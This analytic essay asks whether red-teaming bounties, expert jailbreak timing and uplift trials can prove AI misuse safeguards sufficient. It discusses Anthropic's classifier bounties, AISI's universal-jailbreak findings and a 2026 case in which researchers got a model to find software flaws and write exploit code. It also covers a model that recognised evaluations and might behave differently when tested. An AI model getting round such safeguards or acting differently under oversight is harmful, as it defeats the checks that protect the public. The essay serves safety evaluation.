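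When jailbreaks are rare, an ordinary red-teaming exercise finds too few to test patching well. The developer can then make several variations of each jailbreak, give them to different testers, and see how well the patches hold. Testers hand over the jailbreaks that work, which criminals have no reason to do, so the result means little unless the developer patches only what it would have noticed in real use.

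### Anthropic's exercises

Anthropic has published the counts from several exercises. In the earliest, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a prototype of the classifiers that Anthropic's current policy uses as its benchmark. They ran a bounty through HackerOne, which organises such programmes, and invited 405 of 800 applicants, about 183 of whom actively took part. The testers had to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but warn that this may be too high because they calibrated it on hours the testers reported themselves.

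The testers submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine contained such answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, the best report contained answers to five questions, and the best tester got answers to six across all their reports. At half detail, over 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and only four contained one to the hardest, so a different set of ten questions could have made the same prototype look much better or worse.

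The human testing gave good evidence about the prototype, but Anthropic could not have sold that system because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked over 95% of a set of new attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But those attacks were automated, so the evidence from human testers applies to the prototype and not to the version with the low refusal rate.

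Two other results complicate the count of zero. Many of the best reports won marks from the grading system with long or reworded answers that Sharma and colleagues thought were much less useful than their scores suggested, so the test may have overstated the testers' success. On the other hand, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. It turned out to depend on a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, and Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable for a paper about classifiers, but a proof that the safeguards are sufficient would have to count it, because customers use the whole system, including its errors.

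The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the goal of finding a universal jailbreak, and thought that a jailbreak covering only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs reliable, detailed answers at nearly every step of a complex process. That reasoning is sound for a novice but much weaker for a trained chemist who is missing one step. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* later reported that a bounty on the first-generation classifiers had turned up one universal jailbreak.

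Cunningham and colleagues repeated the exercise on four newer systems, this time with eight questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got more than five of the eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
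|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version, which refused only 0.05% of real traffic. This system was both robust and usable, which is an advance on 2025, when the robust system and the usable one were separate.

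The ranking of the four systems is less certain than it looks in the table. If each query is an independent chance to find something, and the production version were no more robust than the last generation, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of their 14 combined finds would be on the production version. On the same assumption, a single find in 198,000 queries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.024 per thousand, which is higher than the rate measured for the last generation. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test for the two later systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading guides, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. Most of these changes should have made the testers more effective, so they may hide some of the improvement, but they make the comparison harder to interpret.

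According to a footnote, expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. This may matter more than the counts from the bounty, which had recorded none in 569,000 queries.

### How long a universal jailbreak takes

AISI's own testers are specialists, and they report how long they take to break safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. These attacks obtained answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

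AISI compares how long its testers took to get answers about biological misuse from two leading systems, which it does not name, released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

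Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, even though AISI gives only one time for each system. If search times vary like waiting times for a rare event, the later of two equally strong systems would appear this much stronger in about one comparison in 41. Chance would be a more likely explanation if AISI picked this pair because the gap was striking, which it may have done. The seven-hour figure is a much less reliable guide to the average search time. On the same assumption, that average could plausibly be anywhere from about two hours to well over a hundred.

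Biology is also one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found it much easier to get prohibited answers on other topics, and basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack. AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into defences.

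The time experts need to evade a safeguard can also become outdated as a measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The measured time is for experts working by hand, so a developer would have to measure it again once attackers could get such a tool.

### What zero successes can prove

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects any other. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. If testers see no successes, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value it cannot rule out satisfies

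(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. So p is about 3/n, which is where the 3,000 clean attempts suggested for Heron came from. The exact calculation for its threshold of 0.1% is

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2,

which means that the testers must make 2,995 attempts without a success.

Safeguards that meet the threshold can often fail this test. If Heron's true rate were 0.05%, half the threshold, it would get through 2,995 attempts without a successful attack only about 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 0.0017%, nearly 60 times lower than the threshold. A developer can plan a test that allows a few successful attacks, but it has to be longer. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,740 attempts if one attack succeeds and about 10,500 if five do.

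Five successes in 3,000 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.35%, so a developer that had promised to show a rate below 0.1% would have failed to do so. But the result would not show that the safeguards had missed the threshold either, because a system with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would produce five or more successes about 18% of the time. The developer therefore has to say in advance which side bears the burden of proof.

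Many attempts are also too poor to test the safeguards, because they would fail even without them. Sharma and colleagues tried a random tenth of their testers' queries on several versions of the model. With no safeguards, only about 16% of the queries obtained harmful answers, probably because testers had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to disguise them. Refusal training reduced the rate to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The safeguards therefore stopped about 97% of the attacks that could have worked, rather than the 99.5% that the last figure alone might suggest. If Heron's 2,995 attempts were of the same quality, only about 480 would test the safeguards, and the upper bound would be 0.6% instead of 0.1%.

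### Why attempts are not independent

Testers' attempts, like those of real attackers, are rarely independent, because each is a step in a search. All 500 variations of a hopeless idea will fail, and the first success with a good one leads to many more. Different testers' results are also correlated, because testers read the same forums and start from the same known attacks.

Suppose 30 testers each make 100 attempts on Heron, and all 3,000 attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.1%. If each tester's attempts succeed or fail as a block, there are only 30 independent results, and the developer can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of such testers would succeed. The actual degree of dependence is somewhere between these two cases. A developer could estimate it from how successes cluster, but not when every attempt has failed.

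The choice of unit also changes what Anthropic's exercises show. No universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries would imply a rate below about 0.0015% per query, far below Heron's threshold. But a query in a bounty is often one message in a long search, so a single message chosen at random would not be expected to produce a universal jailbreak. For the 2025 prototype, it makes more sense to count people. No universal jailbreak among 183 active testers means, at 95% confidence, that at most 1.6% of similar people would find one with similar effort. If 1,000 such people tried, up to about 16 could still find one.

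Testing can also be measured in hours. If discoveries arrive at a constant rate, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak on the production version rule out, at the same confidence, a rate higher than about one every 580 hours. The rate is unlikely to be constant, since testers learn, and it certainly differs between people. AISI's experts needed about seven hours to break the better-defended of the two systems they tested. AISI doesn't say whose system it was, so a direct comparison isn't possible. A closer comparison is possible for Anthropic's two-stage version, where the experts also succeeded and the bounty had not. A large total from testers of mixed ability can include few hours from anyone capable of succeeding, even if the testers resemble real attackers in every other respect.

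### Very low failure rates

Engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem with aircraft software. Showing by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure. This is around 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, both from 1993, conclude that testing cannot establish such rates in general.

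Littlewood and Strigini also gave a rule of thumb that someone who knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failing should expect only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. For the 2025 prototype, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak would justify roughly even odds of getting through another 4,720 hours of similar attacks without one. A popular model may face that many hours of attack soon after its release.

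Developers use more than one safeguard, but this reduces the testing needed only if the safeguards are assumed to fail independently. Suppose a classifier and the model's own refusals each miss about 3% of attacks. If they fail independently, only about 0.1% of attacks get past both. Showing that a safeguard misses no more than about 3% takes 94 attempts, all of them blocked. Testing both therefore takes fewer than 200 attempts, compared with 2,995 to show the 0.1% rate directly, though with slightly less confidence in the combined figure. Butler and Finelli considered the same proposal for software, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions check one another. They argued that nobody could confirm by experiment that the versions fail independently at the rates in question. Confirming independence for Heron would mean measuring how often both safeguards fail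 together, which again takes thousands of attempts.

Partial independence between safeguards is easier to support than full independence. Cunningham and colleagues compared a separate classifier with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. The errors of the probe and the classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, and the combination blocked more attacks than either did alone. This is a good reason to build safeguards of different kinds, but it doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates, which would assume that their errors are fully independent.

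A better reply is that misuse safeguards may not need to be nearly as reliable as aircraft software. Heron's tolerance requires that four out of five criminal groups fail. Suppose the developer hires 14 teams, each as skilled as a criminal group and working for as many hours as one would. If all 14 fail, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one group in five would succeed, because 0.8^14 is about 0.04. Attempts within a team need not be independent, since the developer counts only whole teams. At 200 hours per team, the exercise would take 2,800 hours, less than Anthropic's testers spent in 2025.

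This works only if groups keep their discoveries to themselves. Suppose there are 50 groups and the first to find a universal jailbreak publishes it. To keep the chance that any of them succeeds below one in five, the developer has to keep each group's chance below about 0.45%. Showing that would take about 670 red teams, all of which fail to find a jailbreak. Measuring effort makes the proof practical for jailbreaks that stay private. For jailbreaks that are published, the developer would have to show that it can patch them before other groups have got what they need.

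## Why can safeguards pass red-teaming and fail in use?

If 670 red teams attacked Heron and all of them failed, its developer would have strong evidence about what red teams can do, but the decision to release the model depends on what criminals can do. To conclude that criminals would also fail, the developer has to assume that its testers were as able and persistent as criminals, that they asked for the right things, and that the graders recognised harmful help. It also has to assume that the testers attacked the same system customers will use, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that people who find jailbreaks don't share them.

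Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026 as its most capable public model, provides a real case for checking these assumptions. It is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted partners because of its hacking abilities. Fable 5 adds classifiers that pass requests about hacking to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the results of attacks on these safeguards by several groups.

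| Testers | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
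| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working attack on a Firefox flaw |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | None |
| Anthropic's automated tester | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

None of them found a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off.

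### Testers and attackers

The unnamed partner and AISI both tested the launch version and got very different results. Fable 5 refused all of the partner's harmful single requests, with or without a jailbreak, so a developer that had hired only the partner would have reported a perfect score. AISI's specialists found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack by itself, though not reliably a whole one. AISI warned that its findings were interim and came from a compressed test.

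Red-teaming results depend on the attackers' tools as well as their skill. People in the bounties could not connect their own programs to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated tester could rewind and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's normal safeguards. Anthropic doesn't see the 5% as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. But the tester ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than the one it was attacking, so a better automated attacker might complete more tasks.

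Real users also have far more time in total than red-teamers. If one in 100,000 of a model's 100 million users spent an hour attacking it, that would be 1,000 hours of attacks, as many as in the whole public bounty.

Attackers may also have more to gain than testers. Suppose a tester thinks that another 40 hours of work has a 1% chance of winning $30,000. The expected reward is $300, or $7.50 an hour, so she stops. A ransomware gang that expects to make $2 million from the same jailbreak would value those 40 hours at $20,000. A bounty that pays only for success therefore loses testers just when the safeguards start to look strong. After nobody broke Fable 5 in the private competition, Anthropic continued the testing as hourly paid work, partly to keep the testers engaged.

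Testers have some advantages over attackers, since they don't fear arrest and often know how the safeguards work. Where testers have less time than attackers, longer tests, permanent bounties and automated testers can make up for some of the difference. Hiring specialists can make up for some of the difference in skill. But whether the testers are strong enough depends on which attackers the developer has in mind, because a team that is stronger than a fraudster can still be weaker than an intelligence service.

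### Requests and grades

Anthropic gave its testers tasks that covered exploiting software flaws, writing ransomware and worms, and breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. The list didn't include finding flaws, although the classifiers were meant to block that too. Finding flaws was most of what Amazon's researchers later got Fable 5 to do.

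ALICE, another outside tester, had seen a sign of this weakness. It could not complete any of the set tasks, but it noticed that the safeguards were inconsistent about borderline requests, which can serve attackers or defenders. In hindsight, this may have been the most useful finding in the system card, and a count of completed tasks would have left it out.

The usual fix is to use a conservative set of requests, like the one Clymer and colleagues propose, but such a set is harder to write for hacking than for biological weapons. Security staff routinely look for flaws in software, so some requests that would help an attacker will always look legitimate. The developer therefore has to decide before the test which red-team successes count against the safeguards.

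Graders then have to recognise those successes. On ExploitBench, a set of exercises in turning browser flaws into attacks, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but on average only after 27 turns. An attacker could keep whatever the model had produced by then, and a count of flagged runs doesn't show whether that output was useful. Anthropic's launch announcement has a more relevant result, that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a group of hacking tasks, though nobody was trying to evade the classifiers.

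Comparing the answers with a weaker model's, as well as an unguarded model's, would help graders, though they may still disagree. Much of the later dispute over Fable 5 was about whether its answers to Amazon's researchers were harmful at all.

### The system under test

Most of the outside testing used a substitute for Fable 5. In the public bounty, people attacked Opus 4.8, which was protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe. A probe has to be trained on one model's internal activity, so success or failure against one probe may not carry over to another. Anthropic lists this as one reason for limited confidence in the bounty results.

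Safeguards also change between test and release. Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox attack on an earlier version and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. Anthropic changed the classifiers again at the end of June and now offers a later model, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Running a fixed collection of attacks on the live system after each change would catch the most obvious failures. Skilled testers should also get the exact version that customers will use, as AISI did.

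A model might behave differently in a test than in use, even if the software is identical. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 referred to being evaluated more often than earlier models did, and that signs of this awareness did not always appear in its written reasoning. The company thinks this probably did not seriously undermine its assessment of the model's own conduct, partly because it ran some tests in real working environments that the model seemed unable to tell apart from ordinary use.

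Red-teaming makes misuse safeguards look better than they are if the model refuses disguised requests more often when they look like tests, and worse if the model treats tests as harmless and complies. Classifiers that read only the text should be less affected. A probe might be affected because the internal activity it reads could differ between tests and real use, but this is speculation. A developer could check for this problem by comparing how often the model refuses test requests and similar requests from real users.

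### Who finds a jailbreak first

Anthropic says it wants itself and its partners to find major jailbreaks before malicious users do. If friendly testers and attackers are equally skilled and search independently, the testers' chance of finding a given jailbreak first equals their share of the total search hours. If testers spend 1,000 hours and attackers spend 10,000, that chance is about 9%. If both spend the same number of hours, it is 50%, but the testers' chance of finding all of three jailbreaks first is only 12.5%.

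A bounty improves the odds that the developer learns of a jailbreak before attackers do. It adds hours of testing by people who report what they find, and it pays people who might otherwise publish their findings. Once a jailbreak is public, the developer has to notice its use and block it quickly, which is partly why Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

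The Amazon technique became public within days. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, and she outlined the method in her company's post *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 was offline by then, but if it had still been running, anyone who read the post could have tried the method.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), Amazon's chief executive told senior officials about the finding, and it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

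Accounts conflict about what followed on Friday 12 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, while a source at Anthropic says the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

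That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

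The government may have approved the safeguards it later found inadequate. A person close to the company says in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that officials helped test Fable 5 and agreed to its release.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave users nothing new. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concludes that the bypass gave access to none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, and describes the work it allowed as routine and defensive.

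Moussouris agrees that the requests were defensive and does not think they amounted to a bypass. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, but Moussouris wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The signatures are therefore better evidence of the signers' opinions about export controls than evidence about the bypass.

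Anthropic's comparison supports a narrower conclusion than Anthropic draws. According to Luta Security, Amazon's researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. If weaker models find the same flaws, those flaws were fairly easy to find. The comparison doesn't show what the technique would have got Fable 5 to do on harder code.

A better test would use the technique on tasks where the strong and weak models perform differently. For example, without safeguards Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a set of Firefox flaws, while Opus 4.8 managed 8.8%. If Fable 5 scored about 9% with the technique, Anthropic would be right that the technique unlocked nothing special. A score closer to 88% would mean Amazon had found something serious and tried it only on easy targets. Anthropic may well be right, since harder tasks take longer and give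 the classifiers more chances to intervene, but it doesn't report such a test in its post.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also argues that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. This argument does not depend on how serious the bypass was. AISI had broken every system it had tested, which supports the first claim. The second follows if governments would treat any narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall. Neither claim shows that Fable 5's safeguards were sufficient, because a risk that no developer can remove may still be too large to accept.

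### The government's grounds

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June gave a different reason from Sacks's. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which uses in military intelligence the models made possible. It also questions whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export.

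In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that, when pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the department that tests AI models. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Both statements can be true, because strong safeguards may still leave more risk than a government will accept. Without a stated limit on acceptable risk, outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

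What would count as a repair depends on which reason was the real one. A classifier that blocks one jailbreak is a reasonable answer if officials were worried about that jailbreak, but it would do little against an intelligence service that could keep looking for others for months. The department lifted the controls after Anthropic added the classifier and made some promises. According to the letter that Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman describe, these included working with the government on protocols for future models and reporting malicious activity. That outcome fits Sacks's explanation better than Lutnick's, even though Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, still referred to "diversion risks". After the partial reopening on 26 June, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return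 of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns about jailbreaks.

### Which threshold did the bypass breach?

The bypass does not seem to have breached any safeguard threshold Anthropic had published. The company's compliance framework has two tiers of cyber risk, which inform the safeguards a model needs before broad release. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier and said it had chosen to add the extra classifiers.

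The system card comes closest to setting a standard. It says Anthropic expects the classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but it doesn't define "hold up". If it means that experts get no prohibited answers at all, the safeguards failed before launch, because AISI needed only a few hours to get some. The Amazon bypass is irrelevant if the standard is only that nobody finds a universal jailbreak. The launch announcement sets a goal of making jailbreaks slow and costly enough for Anthropic to catch them before anyone uses them at scale, but doesn't quantify it.

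The bypass crossed the line at which the classifiers were supposed to act. Anthropic says it sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the harmful ones, and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It classes Amazon's technique as a minor jailbreak, one that got into the margin but did not reach the dangerous requests. A margin is a sensible precaution, but if only Anthropic knows where it ends, Anthropic can say after a failure that the margin worked.

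The government did not publish a threshold either. Officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, if The Executive Brief's *White House tells Anthropic to block jailbreaks for Fable 5 release* correctly summarises a report by WIRED. That would be a clear limit, but no amount of testing could show that a model meets it. The government cannot have held to it for long, since it let Fable 5 return while Anthropic was still saying that no model could be made fully robust.

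### What "over 99%" proves

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This is good evidence that someone who copies the technique will usually fail. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had said how many attempts it made. At 95% confidence, blocking 300 out of 300 attempts would only just support a block rate of at least 99%.

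The figure is also less reassuring because attackers can retry. An attacker who succeeds 1% of the time has about a 50% chance of at least one success in 69 independent attempts. Anthropic suggests that the output might be useless, but that judgment depends on the grader.

The larger limitation is that Anthropic trained the classifier to stop this particular technique. If attackers used 20 equally good techniques equally often and the classifier stopped one, successful attacks would fall by about 5%, then recover once the attackers who had relied on the blocked technique switched to another. The classifier may also stop similar techniques, but testing it on the original can't show how many. A more informative test would give skilled people the old technique and the new classifier, and measure how long they take to make the technique work again. The classifier has made evasion considerably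 harder if they need a month, but has achieved very little if they need only an afternoon.

Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block this behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. At launch, the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic gives no updated figure for this, which makes the 99% hard to judge.

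### A scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic blames part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. Breadth is the number of offensive tasks it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little skilled effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and discoverability is how easily someone can obtain it.

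On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain and breadth. It would probably score low on ease of weaponisation too, because Moussouris describes several manual steps. Its discoverability rose when she published her post, although neither the model nor the technique had changed. A jailbreak would therefore need a new score whenever news of it spread.

The draft of 30 June does not explain how to combine the four scores, and it specifies a response only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed that severity. The scale can therefore help decide what to fix first after a discovery, but it is not yet a standard that safeguards must meet before release.

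A developer could promise, for instance, that two weeks of attacks by named experts will produce no jailbreak that scores high on both capability gain and breadth. Testers could then show that the developer had missed this target. With such a target, the argument in June would have been about whether the bypass deserved a high score, a narrower question than whether it threatened national security.

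Much would then depend on the score for capability gain, which is the hardest of the four to measure. Anthropic estimated it by checking whether other models could produce the same output. That comparison can show that one model is no more useful than another for a particular task, but not how much either helps someone trying to break into a network.

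## What can uplift trials show about safeguards?

An uplift trial is the most direct way to learn how much a model helps people. It randomly assigns some participants to use the model and others to work without it, and gives them all a safe stand-in task. A trial can also test safeguards, but only if it has three groups, and most published trials have two or fewer.

### The three groups

An uplift trial can compare three groups of volunteers. All three have the internet, but the first has no model, the second has the model without safeguards, and the third has the model with safeguards. Suppose 5% of the first group succeed, 25% of the second and 8% of the third. Without safeguards, the model adds 20 percentage points, which helps to show whether it has crossed a capability threshold. The safeguards remove 17 of those points. The remaining uplift is three points, and a safeguard threshold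 would limit that figure. Clymer and colleagues estimate the same three levels (with no model, before safeguards and after safeguards) when they calculate risk, while a trial would measure them on people.

To test safeguards, an uplift trial has to compare people with no model, people with the unguarded model and people with the guarded model. Without the group that has no model, the trial cannot measure how much uplift remains once the safeguards are in place. Without the group that has the unguarded model, a small remaining uplift could mean either that the safeguards work or that the model was never much use. Most trials leave out the group with the guarded model, so they cannot test the safeguards at all.

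Developers often run uplift trials without safeguards, partly because they mainly want to find out whether a model is dangerous, and safeguards interfere with measuring that. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that refusals lowered scores in red-teaming and uplift trials, so participants generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. This is the right choice for measuring a model's worst-case capabilities.

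Uplift trials also struggle to test safeguards because they replace dangerous tasks with safe ones, which safeguards ought to allow. A model that helps a volunteer grow harmless cells is working as intended. In June 2026, Anthropic had biologists design a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Because the task was beneficial, refusals were not a problem and Anthropic could use the final version of Mythos 5, but for the same reason the exercise could not have shown whether the safeguards would stop anything.

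A developer could get around this by training a copy of its classifiers to block the stand-in as thoroughly as the deployed classifiers block the real thing. The trial would then test a copy of the safeguards rather than the ones customers encounter. The developer would also have to let volunteers try jailbreaks, and probably provide help from someone good at finding them. Otherwise the third group would show only how the safeguards perform against people who give up after one refusal.

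### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of novices doing this kind of work in a physical laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All first had four hours of training in using large language models (LLMs). Then 76 worked with the internet alone, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

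The tasks used harmless materials to represent stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. In the core sequence of tasks, volunteers had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. They also had a preparatory task and a measurement task. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

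Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The LLM group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

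Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that access to LLMs multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that access helped at all. The interval for finishing the whole core sequence also happens to end at 2.62. An unplanned analysis deserves less trust than a planned one, but the intermediate steps also suggest a benefit, and a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

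The models ran without safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues mention no change to refusal training in their description of the set-up, so the models may still have refused occasional requests. The LLM group therefore used something close to a pre-mitigation model, and no participant used a fully safeguarded one.

The result therefore can't show whether safeguards work. If a model gives novices no advantage when its classifiers are off, perfect classifiers would produce the same success rate as useless ones. A developer could instead use the trial to argue that the models of mid-2025 were below the capability threshold and did not need strong safeguards yet, but that argument requires the true effect to be close to zero.

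### "No significant difference"

The trial does not show that, because its confidence interval includes both a three-quarters reduction in the chance of success and a more than two-and-a-half-fold increase. In percentage points, a standard calculation from the published counts gives a range from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. A developer that had promised to keep uplift below one percentage point could not cite this trial as evidence that it had done so.

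Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, much higher than the rates they observed. At the observed rates, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data make that hard to believe. A small trial rarely provides enough data to do that, so small trials tend to look reassuring. To support a claim of sufficiency, the developer has to start from the opposite assumption, that the remaining uplift is at least as large as some margin, and collect enough data to refute it. Medical researchers do this to show that a cheaper drug is not meaningfully worse than an established one. As with any safeguard threshold, the developer has to base the margin on the risk tolerance and set it before the trial starts.

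### How many volunteers it takes

The number of people needed per group is roughly

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the two groups. The values of a and b depend on how often the researchers are willing to be wrong. For a two-sided 5% test, which looks for a difference in either direction, a is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists, b is 0.84. In a trial that looks for a difference, d is the difference itself. To detect a rise in success from 5% to 10%, n is about

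(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 430,

and a common refinement raises this to 435.

In a trial meant to rule out uplift, d is the distance between the true uplift and the margin. Suppose the guarded model really adds nothing and the developer wants to show that it adds no more than one point. The test is now one-sided, so a falls to 1.645, and n is about

(1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.0475) / 0.01² ≈ 5,900.

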